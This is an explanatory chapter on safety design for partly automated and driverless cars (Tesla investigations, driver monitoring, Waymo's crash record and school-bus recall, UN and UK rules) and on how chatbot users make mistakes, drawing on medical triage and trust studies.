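NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), which closed the investigation, concluded that Tesla had combined a "weak driver engagement system" with a system that let drivers do a great deal, and that this led to "foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes". NHTSA thus held Tesla to account for what its customers did against its instructions, much as the third Swedish statement of 1997 returns responsibility to designers when users fail.

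The lesson of the Williston crash had apparently not been learned by July 2023, when another Tesla hit a lorry crossing a rural highway, this time in Warrenton, Virginia, and someone died. The agency concluded that an attentive driver would have seen the lorry in time to avoid it.

### Did the recall work?

Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars in December 2023, acknowledging that Autopilot's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse. According to the recall notice Teslarati quotes, a software update added checks when drivers switched on Autosteer or used it away from motorways, and suspended drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention.

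Software can reach existing cars much faster than a new safety device can spread through a country's fleet. Tesla had updated 98.8 percent of the recalled cars by January 2026, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026), but that figure measures only how many cars received the update.

On the day it closed the first investigation, the agency opened another into whether the remedy was adequate. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites 20 crashes after the update and worrying results from preliminary tests. Owners had to switch on part of the remedy themselves, and drivers could easily switch it off, so the drivers who most needed that part would be the least likely to use it. Twenty crashes among two million cars show that the update did not solve the problem completely, but they do not show that it failed, since it could have prevented many others.

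### Tesla's newer system in 2026

Tesla's more capable system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, also handles city streets and junctions. Despite the name, the driver must supervise it at all times. By March 2026, FSD was under three federal investigations at once, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*.

NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers nine crashes, one fatal, involving Tesla's FSD in conditions that can impair its cameras, such as sun glare and airborne dust. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system either did not detect that its visibility had deteriorated or did not alert the driver until immediately before impact. It also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. According to Tesla's analysis, a later update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes.

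Bainbridge warned that automatic systems "should fail obviously", because a machine that compensates for a growing problem hides it until the operator can no longer fix it. A driver may see glare on the windscreen without knowing that the cameras have lost the car in front. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a July letter to Tesla, NHTSA raises the possibility that the drivers did not know that the system was impaired or that it was up to them to intervene. NHTSA also asks for everything connected with an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". Tesla began replacing its combination of cameras and radar with cameras alone in 2021.

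In another investigation, NHTSA is examining whether a car's manoeuvres can be too sudden for even an attentive driver to supervise. Its *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes, in which cars reportedly ran red lights, entered oncoming lanes or broke other traffic rules. Some had stopped at the red light and then set off again. The agency repeats that the driver "remains fully responsible at all times", but even attentive drivers could not meet that responsibility if the car left them too little time to react.

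Fatal crashes continue, though the public often learns little about them. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) reports the death of a school board member in New Jersey. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) described three more cases from partly redacted federal records.

The fact that driver assistance was engaged does not establish what caused a crash. In June 2026 a Tesla ran into a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman. Early reports said the driver had been using driver assistance, and *Tesla crash under investigation in US* (The Straits Times, 2026) noted that NHTSA had opened nearly 50 special investigations of such Tesla crashes since 2016. A month later, investigators said the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down, which the Associated Press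 (2026), in *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash*, took as a sign that the software was not at fault. If the driver mistook the accelerator for the brake, it was an ordinary slip that designers should expect in any car.

### Can a car keep its driver attentive?

Carmakers monitor drivers mainly with a steering-column sensor that can detect slight turns of the wheel, or a camera that can follow the driver's head and eyes. If the driver seems inattentive, the car typically shows a message, then sounds an alarm, and may eventually slow down or refuse further assistance.

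Wheel sensors measure attention badly. In 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, reported on 14 people who drove more than 12,000 miles with Autopilot over a month. They received 3,858 attention warnings, about half of them while they had at least one hand on the wheel. The drivers learned to respond quickly to the first warning, so fewer warnings escalated. They may have been paying more attention, or they may just have learned how to stop the warnings. People can do a required task without paying attention, as the operators did when they copied down readings without noticing them.

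Cameras that monitor the driver detect distraction sooner than sensors in the steering wheel. When the American Automobile Association tested four cars in 2022, those with cameras alerted an inattentive driver about 50 seconds earlier on average. At 110 km/h, a car travels 1.5 km in that time. The difference is large, though four cars are too few to estimate it precisely.

Drivers' habits also change as they get used to a system. The IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 20 drivers for a month, half of them in Volvos with lane centring. By the end, those ten drivers were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement, such as using a phone, as at the start. A study that covers only people's first hour with a system may therefore make it look safer than it is. But with only ten drivers, one or two careless people can change the result a lot.

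One experiment suggests that watching the road may not be enough to prevent a crash. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor and colleagues had 76 people supervise a very reliable automated car on a test track for about half an hour. The researchers told them about the car's limits, and reminders kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Then the automated car failed to react to a stationary car or a large bag in its path. Twenty-one people (28 percent) hit the obstacle while looking straight at it, apparently because they expected the car to deal with it.

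Some participants may have trusted the researchers to keep them safe on the test track, but drivers on real roads can have similar expectations. In a 2022 IIHS survey of about 600 owners, 53 percent of those with General Motors' Super Cruise said they were comfortable treating their car as self-driving, compared with 42 percent for Autopilot and 12 percent for Nissan's ProPILOT Assist. Super Cruise users were the most overconfident, even though the system uses a camera to check that drivers are watching the road. They may have differed from Nissan owners to begin with, and Super Cruise allows hands-free driving, which probably encourages trust. Ford's BlueCruise also combines hands-free driving with a camera, and drivers were using it in both fatal crashes that Jennifer Homendy discussed in March 2026.

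### Does partial automation prevent crashes?

Manufacturers could accept some inattention if partly automated cars crashed less often overall, but the evidence that they do is poor. Tesla publishes crash rates for cars using its systems, but NHTSA found that the company mostly received data on crashes in which an airbag or similar device had gone off. Airbags deploy in only 18 percent of the crashes that American police record. Tesla's data can also miss a severe crash if the car's antenna is damaged or there is no mobile coverage.

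Even complete figures would need careful interpretation. Drivers have tended to use Autopilot on motorways, where crashes per kilometre are rare with or without it. They also take over when conditions get difficult, so a crash on ice may be attributed to manual driving. In a June letter citing a Reuters investigation, Senator Markey's office (2026) accused Tesla of promoting FSD with misleading statistics. This is a politician's allegation, but the gaps that NHTSA documented make it hard for outsiders to check Tesla's claims.

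Insurance and police records allow a better comparison. In 2024 the IIHS and its sister organization, the Highway Loss Data Institute, studied Nissan and BMW cars with and without partial automation. They found no convincing evidence that partial automation prevented crashes beyond those already prevented by automatic braking and similar features. Nissans with the more advanced system did crash less, but the difference also appeared on slow roads, where people would seldom use the system, so something else about the cars or their owners probably explains the difference. The study covered older systems, and FSD in 2026 may perform differently. For now, the evidence that partial automation improves safety is much weaker than the evidence for median barriers or seat belt reminders.

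### What rules and ratings require

UN Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, sets rules for partly automated cars in Europe and other places that apply it. A car must monitor whether its driver is engaged, give escalating warnings if not, and stop if the driver does not respond. It must also disable its automation for drivers who repeatedly fail to pay attention. A later amendment allows hands-free driving on motorways, which makes monitoring the driver's eyes more important.

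EU law separately requires new cars, partly automated or not, to warn distracted drivers. Above 50 km/h, the car must warn a driver who has looked away from the road, typically down at a phone or screen, for about 3.5 seconds. A car at 110 km/h travels more than 100 metres in that time. The United States does not apply the UN regulations, and NHTSA has mostly dealt with weak driver monitoring through investigations and recalls after crashes.

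Safety ratings put pressure on carmakers where the law does not. Euro NCAP began grading driver assistance in 2020. It gave Tesla's Model 3 a score of 87 out of 100 for how well the car assisted and 36 for how well it kept the driver engaged. Euro NCAP counted only the lower score, so a carmaker could not make up for poor engagement with more capable automation. In 2024 the IIHS rated the safeguards of 14 systems sold in the United States and found 11 poor, two marginal and one acceptable.

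### Is monitoring forgiving design?

Like a seat belt reminder, a driver monitor detects that the driver has failed to do something and makes a noise. But fastening a belt takes one movement and protects the driver for the whole trip, while paying attention takes continuous effort. A monitor that only sounds an alarm adds to the driver's burden, because it requires hours of vigilance that few people can manage. Its recordings can also help a company prove later that the driver looked away. Used this way, a monitor could make the driver a more effective "moral crumple zone", a person who absorbs the blame when an automated system fails.

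Whether driver monitoring makes a car more forgiving depends on how the car responds to inattention. Since 2026, Euro NCAP has rewarded cars that adjust their safety systems to the driver's state, for instance by warning or braking earlier when the driver is looking away. A car that slows down and stops when its driver falls asleep is forgiving in the same way as a barrier, because the driver's failure no longer leads directly to a crash. Locking an inattentive driver out of the automated system is harder to classify. It removes the temptation to stop watching, but it also returns all of the driving to someone who may be tired.

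Monitoring also does not help the people in Victor's experiment who watched the obstacle and still hit it, or a driver whose car suddenly turns into an oncoming lane. Bainbridge argued that failures that develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response, and that engineers should not build the system if they cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. For a partly automated car, that could mean slowing down in glare until it can stop within the distance its cameras can see, or refusing to operate on roads where lorries cross and the car cannot reliably detect them. Such limits would make the product less convenient, which gives manufacturers a commercial reason to rely on the driver instead.

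## How safe must a driverless car be, and what must it forgive?

A driverless car has no supervisor who might stop paying attention, but it also has nobody inside to catch the software's mistakes. The company that runs it must prevent deaths from those mistakes and from other people's.

### Do roads need driverless cars to reach zero deaths?

Lie and colleagues, who include Claes Tingvall, think driverless cars are probably not needed to prevent most road deaths. A driverless car doesn't drink, speed or get tired, but existing devices can stop human drivers from doing most of this. By their estimate, Swedish road deaths would fall by at least 25 percent if nobody broke the speed limit, and by another 25 percent if nobody drove drunk. Preventing fatigue and distraction as well would leave very few deaths.

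They also think that replacing the driver may be harder than helping the driver. Sweden has 5 million cars and lorries and about 200 deaths a year linked to them, so a vehicle would run on average for 25,000 years before somebody died. They expect a well-equipped recent car to run for 50,000 years before a death. Software that does all the driving has to match people through all those uneventful hours, including in strange situations where humans are good at acting "approximately right". A device that steps in only when the driver does something dangerous has much less to do.

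This argument's weakness is that it depends on drivers and governments accepting the devices. Alcohol interlocks have existed for decades, but few private buyers have one. One of the four co-authors, Ola Boström, also worked for Veoneer, which made safety systems for human-driven cars. Still, the argument makes the right comparison. A driverless car should have to do better than both today's average driver and a human in a car with good safety equipment.

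### A benchmark from the railways

People tolerate more risk when they drive than when somebody else does. In a driverless car everyone is a passenger, so Lie and colleagues propose holding it to the standard of trains and airliners. They put the acceptable risk on railways at one death per billion operating hours (10⁻⁹ per hour), though the figure is misprinted as "10⁹ fatalities per operating hours".

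With the exponent corrected, the rest of the calculation makes sense. At that rate, the European Union would have fewer than 185 road deaths a year, about 1/140 of the number in 2018. This implies about 185 billion hours of travel a year, or about an hour a day for each of the EU's roughly 500 million inhabitants at the time. For the United States, the benchmark is 1/300 of the actual number of deaths.

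The same chapter contains two looser standards. One is a twentieth of the risk of travelling by car, which is given as the equivalent of train and aircraft safety. The other, in the conclusions, is a prediction that the demands on machines will be at least ten times as strict as those on people. Applied to the EU's 2018 toll of about 26,000, a twentieth would allow 1,300 deaths a year and a tenth 2,600, compared with 185 under the railway benchmark. The argument about passengers supports a stricter standard than human driving, but it doesn't show which of these numbers to choose.

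### The case for deploying sooner

Waiting for such a standard could lead to more deaths. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, studied whether it was better to deploy driverless cars when they crash only slightly less than people do or to wait years for much safer ones. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, says on its safety website that RAND found deploying earlier prevented more harm. Waymo has an interest in that conclusion, but the reasoning is easy to check.

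Suppose a country has 1,000 road deaths a year, and driverless cars could replace all its human drivers at once. If the cars are 10 percent safer than people now and will be 90 percent safer in ten years, deploying them now instead of waiting saves 100 lives a year, or 1,000 over the decade.

The result changes if early crashes cause a public backlash that delays the safer cars. With a two-year delay, the country saves 100 lives instead of 900 in each of those years. It loses 1,600 lives, more than the 1,000 it gains by introducing the cars early. Whether early introduction saves lives overall therefore depends largely on how people react to deaths caused by a machine. This is also why Lie and colleagues think incidents must be very rare for the public to accept the technology.

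The two sides also assume different alternatives to driverless cars. Advocates of early deployment compare them with people driving as they do now. Lie and colleagues compare them with people whose cars prevent speeding and drunk driving. A driverless car 10 percent safer than today's average would be less safe than that second alternative. A government could pursue both driverless cars and these safeguards in ordinary cars, since private companies pay for most driverless car development.

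### How far ahead the car can see

A driverless car must also follow rules that people routinely ignore. Article 13 of the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, a 1968 treaty, requires drivers to be able to stop for any foreseeable obstruction. Human drivers often fail to do this in darkness, rain or fog. Lie and colleagues argue that a driverless car could not be allowed to do the same, so the range of its sensors limits how fast it may drive.

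The limit follows from the stopping distance. A car at speed v travels a distance vt during a delay t before the brakes act, then v²/2a while it brakes at a constant rate a. If it has a clear view of d metres, it can stop in time only if

vt + v²/2a ≤ d

If a car has a clear view of 60 metres, reacts after half a second and brakes firmly at 6 m/s², it can stop within that distance from a maximum speed of 24 metres per second, or about 86 km/h. Passengers would find that braking unpleasant. If the car brakes gently at 2 m/s², about 0.2 g, the maximum speed falls to 52 km/h.

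The design's aim matters even more where the car cannot see far ahead. Vision Zero originally tolerated hitting a pedestrian at up to 30 km/h. In the table, the same half-second delay applies to a stationary obstacle or a person who steps out and stops.

| What the designer wants | Clear view of 60 m | Clear view of 10 m |
|---|---|---|
| Hit nothing faster than 30 km/h, braking firmly | 91 km/h | 40 km/h |
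| Hit nothing at all, braking firmly | 86 km/h | 30 km/h |
| Hit nothing at all, braking gently | 52 km/h | 19 km/h |

A car whose passenger expects no collisions and no sudden braking would therefore pass a row of parked cars at about half the speed that the original Vision Zero reasoning allows. On a narrow road with oncoming traffic, each car has only half of the clear view in which to stop. If the clear view is 60 metres, each car has 30 metres, and the limit with firm braking drops from 86 to 58 km/h.

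For this reason, Lie and colleagues expect driverless cars to create more of a mobility problem than a safety problem. They suggest giving the cars separate lanes or closing some streets to human drivers. Roadside sensors could extend the car's view, but Lie and colleagues doubt they would be reliable enough for safety-critical decisions.

They also apply the rule about human failure to machines. A driverless car will sometimes misread a situation, so it needs the same belts, airbags and crumple zones as any other car. They recommend separating its emergency braking from the software that normally drives the car, so that one fault cannot disable both. Uber had disabled that kind of backup on its test car in Tempe. Roads must also limit the harm from the machine's errors. A median barrier stops a car that drifts across the road, whether a person or a computer is driving.

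### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles (437 million km) without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Atlanta, Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area. According to Waymo, they had 95 percent fewer crashes with serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 82 percent fewer crashes with any injury. These figures include every such crash, whoever was at fault.

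The human benchmark comes from police records and traffic counts in the same counties. Waymo's researchers left out motorways and gave more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. They also raised the count of crashes with any injury to allow for the roughly 32 percent that people never report to the police. They did not adjust the count of serious crashes in this way, which probably makes human drivers look slightly safer than they are.

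The 95 percent figure is based on very few crashes. It implies about 3 serious ones, where the benchmark predicts 58. If such crashes occur independently, a standard calculation gives a reduction of between 85 and 99 percent, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap. But Waymo uses the police report to classify a crash as serious, and marks it as unknown if it cannot get one. Because the total is so small, even a couple of missing cases could noticeably change the estimate.

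The size of the benefit also depends on the city. Waymo reports 90 percent fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark in San Francisco and 65 percent fewer in Los Angeles. Its own crash rates in the two cities were fairly similar, at 0.67 and 0.86 per million miles, while the human rates were 6.71 and 2.49. Much of the difference therefore comes from the benchmark, and a company could report a larger overall reduction by expanding in cities where people crash more.

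The average for human drivers includes people who are drunk, speeding or looking at a phone. If careful drivers had half as many serious crashes as average ones, in line with the Swedish estimates for speeding and alcohol, the benchmark would still be about 29 crashes, compared with Waymo's 3. Waymo's cars therefore seem likely to be safer than careful humans on the streets where they operate, though nobody has measured how far careful drivers travel in these cities.

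Waymo's employees wrote most of this research, but peer-reviewed journals have published the methods, and outsiders can download the crash data, which come from reports required by NHTSA. A separate study of insurance claims over 25 million miles adds useful evidence from a second source of data, though it is not independent, because the reinsurer Swiss Re worked on it with Waymo. Waymo's injury claims were 92 percent lower than those of human drivers overall and 90 percent lower than those of people driving cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Newer cars therefore closed little of the gap, although few of them would have had the interlocks and speed limiters that Lie and colleagues have in mind.

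Quartz (2026) reports that analysts have criticized the data for covering only urban roads that Waymo had mapped in advance. The cities also have hardly any snow, and the benchmark does not adjust for the time of day. Waymo says it has not driven far enough to draw statistical conclusions about deaths alone.

The company is very far from showing that its cars meet the railway benchmark. If they averaged 30 km/h, they had driven for about 15 million hours. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the death rate is below one per billion hours would take about 3 billion hours without a death, roughly 200 times as many. A regulator who insisted on that standard would have to rely on engineering evidence, because it would be many years before the road record could prove that the cars met it.

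Cheap driverless taxis could also increase traffic. At Waymo's current rates, a driverless car would have to drive more than five times as far as the human-driven car it replaced to cause as many injury crashes. That is reassuring for trips people would otherwise have driven, but a passenger who would otherwise have taken the bus adds a car to the road.

### Other people's mistakes

The types of crash show which mistakes the cars can compensate for. These are Waymo's figures for crashes in which anyone was injured:

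| Type of crash | Benchmark for human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at junctions | 404 | 15 |
| One vehicle hits another from behind | 169 | 88 |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 |

Some of the improvement comes from the cars making fewer mistakes of their own, as in the single-vehicle crashes. But many crashes at junctions begin when another driver runs a red light or turns without looking. A car that monitors the road continuously has a better chance of detecting this in time.

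Waymo's researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in a simulator. The company's software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. Waymo ran the simulation itself, and a reconstruction cannot include everything that made the real crash hard to avoid.

Rear-end crashes have fallen much less and now make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. The figures do not separate crashes in which Waymo's car hit the one ahead from those in which it was hit from behind. A car can do little about an inattentive driver behind it, and braking hard for a pedestrian may even lead to the collision.

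Head-on crashes are another weak point. Waymo had 9 that set off an airbag in either vehicle, against a benchmark of 13, but with numbers this small the difference could easily be chance. The result still fits the argument for median barriers, since even a perfect driver may be unable to avoid an oncoming car that crosses the line.

How much error a car should allow for is partly its designers' choice. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2018), of the driver-assistance company Mobileye, wanted to eliminate nearly all crashes without lowering speeds across the board. They objected that cutting a speed limit from 50 to 30 km/h makes a journey take two-thirds longer. They also criticized automatic braking that reacts only when a collision is two seconds away, because a car doing 36 km/h could follow 3 centimetres behind one going almost as fast without triggering it.

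Their alternative is a safe following distance, which depends on what would happen if the car in front suddenly braked. Leaving out any acceleration by the rear car during its response time, the distance is

d = v₁t + v₁²/2a₁ − v₂²/2a₂

where v₁ and a₁ are the speed and braking of the rear car, v₂ and a₂ those of the front car, and t is the response time. Suppose both cars are doing 90 km/h, the rear car responds in half a second and brakes at 6 m/s², and the front car brakes at 8 m/s². The safe distance is then about 26 metres.

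That 26-metre gap protects against hard braking but not against every mistake. If the front car hits a stationary lorry and stops dead, the rear car needs about 65 metres to stop, so it would hit the wreck at almost 80 km/h. The Mobileye approach deliberately excludes events that its designers consider unreasonable. Its mathematical guarantee holds only if all the vehicles follow the rules and their equipment works, and depending on everyone to follow the rules is nearly the reverse of forgiving design. The claim that the approach would eliminate 99 percent of crashes rests on an assumed failure rate of one in a hundred dangerous situations.

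Of all road users, children break the rules most predictably. Lie and colleagues expect society eventually to demand that driverless cars pose no risk of injury to children walking or cycling. In January 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation after a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026).

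### School buses and fleet-wide correction

In the United States, drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove past them. In one case in Austin, Texas, a student was still in the road, according to the school district's letter quoted by Michigan Public (2025).

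Waymo explained the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The software already had a feature to keep the car from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A new release, which reached most cars in mid-September, changed how the software predicted other road users' behavior, so a car waiting for a school bus could calculate that it was blocking the bus and move on.

The first known case occurred on 22 September. Waymo's engineers found the cause in October, and the company installed a fix in all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. By then the fault had led to 12 traffic citations but no collisions. Every affected car was fixed within eight weeks of the first known case, faster than any campaign could retrain 3,000 human drivers.

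Shared software also spreads mistakes. One person's misunderstanding of the school bus rule doesn't affect other drivers, but a single release gave the same fault to Waymo's whole fleet. Austin's schools had recorded 19 violations by late November, five of them after Waymo wrote on 5 November to reassure the district about its updates (Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* quotes the district's complaint). Some of those five cars may not yet have received the correction. The district asked Waymo to stop driving at the times when children were getting on and off buses, and NHTSA emailed the company to ask whether it had done so (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Pausing the service at those times would have been cruder than a software update, but it would have protected children while engineers checked whether the update worked.

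On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a school bus and sent a question to a remote worker in Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives this preliminary account and adds that five other vehicles passed the bus.

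The remote worker made an ordinary human error, and Waymo's system turned it directly into a dangerous manoeuvre. A more forgiving design could have kept the car still until the bus moved off, or asked a second person before overriding the signs of a stopped school bus. "No worse than a human" can also be a poor standard for a rule that human drivers often break, as the five other vehicles show.

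In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 cars into whether the recall had worked. Most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo finished the update, according to Claims Journal. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports Waymo's reply that it had received no citations involving school buses since March. That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and not every violation leads to a citation.

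In June, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 cars, its fourth recall in 28 months (WFTV's *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 self-driving vehicles over a software issue* (2026)). Some had driven past ramp-closure signs and into motorway construction zones, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. Waymo's comparison with human drivers leaves out motorways, so we can learn little about this kind of failure from its good record on city streets.

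### What UN, British and American rules require

A UN vehicle forum approved the first global rules for driverless cars in June 2026. The rules also cover cars that drive themselves in some conditions but can signal a human to take over. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on Automated Driving Systems*, the draft required the system to be free from unreasonable safety risk and to perform at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver".

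| Rules | Safety threshold | Who decides before the car goes on the road |
|---|---|---|
| UN | No unreasonable risk, and at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver | Depends on each country's system |
| UK | Principles that aim for at least the safety of careful and competent human drivers | The government authorizes the vehicle |
| US | No federal threshold specifically for driverless cars as of March 2026 | The manufacturer certifies that it meets general vehicle standards |

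The British threshold comes from the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. It is stricter than an average-driver standard, because the average includes people who are neither careful nor competent.

Under the UN rules, a manufacturer must present a "safety case", a structured argument with evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable, but there is no maximum crash rate. The manufacturer must also submit to audits, record data and report safety problems after the cars are on the road. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft, quotes a requirement that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision". If a collision is unavoidable, the system must aim to make it less severe. That second duty comes closer to Vision Zero, because it applies even when somebody else made the mistake.

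Nobody has settled what a competent and careful driver would do in a given situation. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) lists explanatory text, proposed by the UK in May 2026, that would let manufacturers explain how they apply the idea. They could model a reference driver or compare particular kinds of behaviour. The choice can decide whether a car passes. If a child steps out 13 metres ahead, a reference driver doing 30 km/h can stop but one doing 50 km/h cannot, so a manufacturer that picked the faster driver could classify the collision as unavoidable.

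The rules are also not yet fully in force. UN News reported in *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) that they were expected to take effect about a month after the June vote. But a United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July gives the countries that apply UN vehicle regulations six months to object to the version that would bind them, and that version fails if more than a fifth of them object. A parallel version covers countries such as the United States, which would have to write it into their own law. Sidley considers it very unlikely that the United States will do so, although it supported the rules. American regulators therefore still rely heavily on recalls and investigations after something has gone wrong, as they did with the school buses.

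A driverless fleet that met the UN threshold could still fall far short of the railway benchmark. If careful, sober drivers caused half as many deaths as today's drivers, an EU fleet that only just matched them would cause about 13,000 deaths a year, 70 times the 185 that Lie and colleagues derive from the railways. A regulator could demand more safety by treating part of that risk as unreasonable, but the rules leave each authority to decide how much.

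## Which mistakes do chatbot users make, and how often?

A passenger in a driverless car has few chances to make a serious mistake, but a chatbot user has many. These mistakes fall into six kinds, shown here with invented examples:

| Mistake | Example |
|---|---|
| Leaving out a crucial fact | A parent asks about a dose without giving the unit of the child's weight |
| Believing a false answer | A tenant misses a deadline because the chatbot gave the wrong date |
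| Using a chatbot for an unsuitable task | A lawyer treats it as a database of court decisions |
| Disclosing something private by accident | An employee pastes in a spreadsheet with a hidden column of salaries |
| Relying on it emotionally | A lonely user stops seeing friends |
| Granting it too much access | A user gives an AI agent, a program that can act for them, control of a whole mailbox to find one invoice |

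Much of the evidence comes from experiments in which researchers gave people a wrong answer and counted how many accepted it. These experiments measure how often users fail to catch an error, but not how often chatbots make one in ordinary use. Estimating how many people come to harm requires both rates.

### A trial of medical guidance

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models help people decide what to do about a medical problem. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, including one about a student with a sudden, very severe headache. They agreed on the best response to each, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

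The researchers randomly divided 1,298 adults in the UK into four groups. Three groups each used one language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge. The researchers also gave the models the full scenarios directly.

| | Models alone | People using the models |
|---|---|---|
| Named at least one relevant condition | 94.9% | Under 34.5% |
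| Chose the best response | 56.3% | Under 44.2% |

The control group chose the best response about as often as the people with a model, but was better at naming a relevant condition. Its odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high, which implies that the control group succeeded at most about 48 percent of the time.

In the transcripts, chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in about 69 percent of conversations, 26 percentage points below their rate when given the full scenario. People then named one in fewer than 34.5 percent of their final answers, a further drop of at least 34 points. The larger drop therefore came after the chatbot had mentioned a relevant condition.

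Part of the first loss occurred because users left out information. Of 30 conversations the researchers read closely, 16 began with only part of the necessary information, and the user mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. The models were also inconsistent. Two people sent very similar messages describing the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

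The second loss arose partly because the chatbots offered several possibilities and left the choice to users. They suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34 percent were relevant. In users' final lists, 38.7 percent were relevant, so users did little better than picking from the suggestions at random.

Two common kinds of test, simulated users and exam questions, would have missed much of this. When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient, it named a relevant condition in 60.7 percent of cases, far more often than real people did. In several cases, a model scored above 80 percent on exam questions about the same conditions, while participants using it scored below 20 percent.

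The participants were acting out a scenario and did not have the symptoms, and the models date from 2024. Newer models probably know more medicine, but the older models alone managed 95 percent, so lack of knowledge can hardly explain why people named so few conditions. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) tested, without human users, how well five models judged the urgency of a medical problem. They were right 63.6 percent of the time on exam-style prompts and 70.1 percent on messages written as a patient might write them. Informal wording may therefore not be the main difficulty, but only a new trial with real people could show whether users now get better results.

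### Leaving out the facts that matter

Doctors expect patients to leave things out, so they ask questions. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients. For 66 of them, the diagnosis doctors made from the referral letter and the patient's history matched their final diagnosis.

When a user leaves out a necessary fact, a chatbot may answer without asking for it. For *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026), two people read 100 vague requests and judged that nearly all of them needed a clarifying question. Without special instructions, the language model Qwen3.5-27B asked one in at most 2 percent of such cases. The two judges had seen the complete version of each request, which made missing details easier to spot, and other models may ask more often. Still, the difference is so large that it would be odd to blame only the user for a missing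 fact.

Users often notice an omission only after they see the answer. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, collected two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and an AI research assistant. The three reworded 203 questions after receiving an answer, and 176 of the new versions (87 percent) added information. The added information was most often the scope of the question, such as a period or a population. The percentage covers only reworded questions, so it is weak evidence of how often people leave things out in general.

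Wen and colleagues then removed such details from test questions. The answers met the original need less well, but their cited sources supported them about as well as before. Checking the sources would therefore not have revealed the problem, because the answers were sound replies to slightly different questions.

Telling users to give full details helps only those who know which details are missing. In *Metacognitive Demands and Strategies While Using Off-The-Shelf AI Conversational Agents* (2026), seven of 15 people who used chatbots for health information were unsure of their own details or could not clearly recall them, especially the timing and frequency of symptoms. Some asked the chatbot to question them instead. When it replied with an overwhelming list of questions, they asked for one at a time.

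### Believing a false answer

In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 180 people use an assistant for everyday decisions such as buying a smart lock. Each person received three plans, two of which broke a stated requirement. One plan, for example, had the lock arriving in two weeks when the user needed it installed within one. The requirements stayed on the screen, so anyone could find the error by comparing the plan with them. People still accepted 39 percent of the flawed plans unchanged, although most participants said they always or often checked details when working with AI.

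The figure rose to 52 percent when the assistant had first asked two clarifying questions. People who answered these questions felt better understood and spent 55 seconds reading the plan instead of 81. They were especially likely to accept errors on the topics the assistant had asked about. They also accepted more of the correct plans, although they reported no more trust in the assistant than people who had not been asked anything. In the paracetamol example, asking "pounds or kilograms?" removes one cause of a wrong dose, but it may also make the parent less likely to check the packet.

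Experience corrects misplaced trust only if people find out that they were wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed five reasoning questions with an assistant that consistently argued for either the correct answer or a wrong one. When people saw the correct answer after each conversation, they learned to follow the right assistant 67 percent of the time and the wrong one 21 percent. Without that feedback, the wrong assistant persuaded them 48 percent of the time and the right one 38 percent.

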